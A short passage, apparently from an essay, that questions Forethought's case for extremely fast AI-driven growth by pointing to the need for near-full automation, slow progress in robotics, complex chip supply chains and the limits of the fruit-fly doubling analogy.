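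The loop also needs full or nearly full automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, robots could speed up production at most tenfold with the same number of workers. Robotics has advanced more slowly than most of AI, and chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers whose work AI would also have to automate. Forethought's best argument that much faster growth is physically possible is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and nobody knows whether machines could make general-purpose chips anywhere near that quickly.
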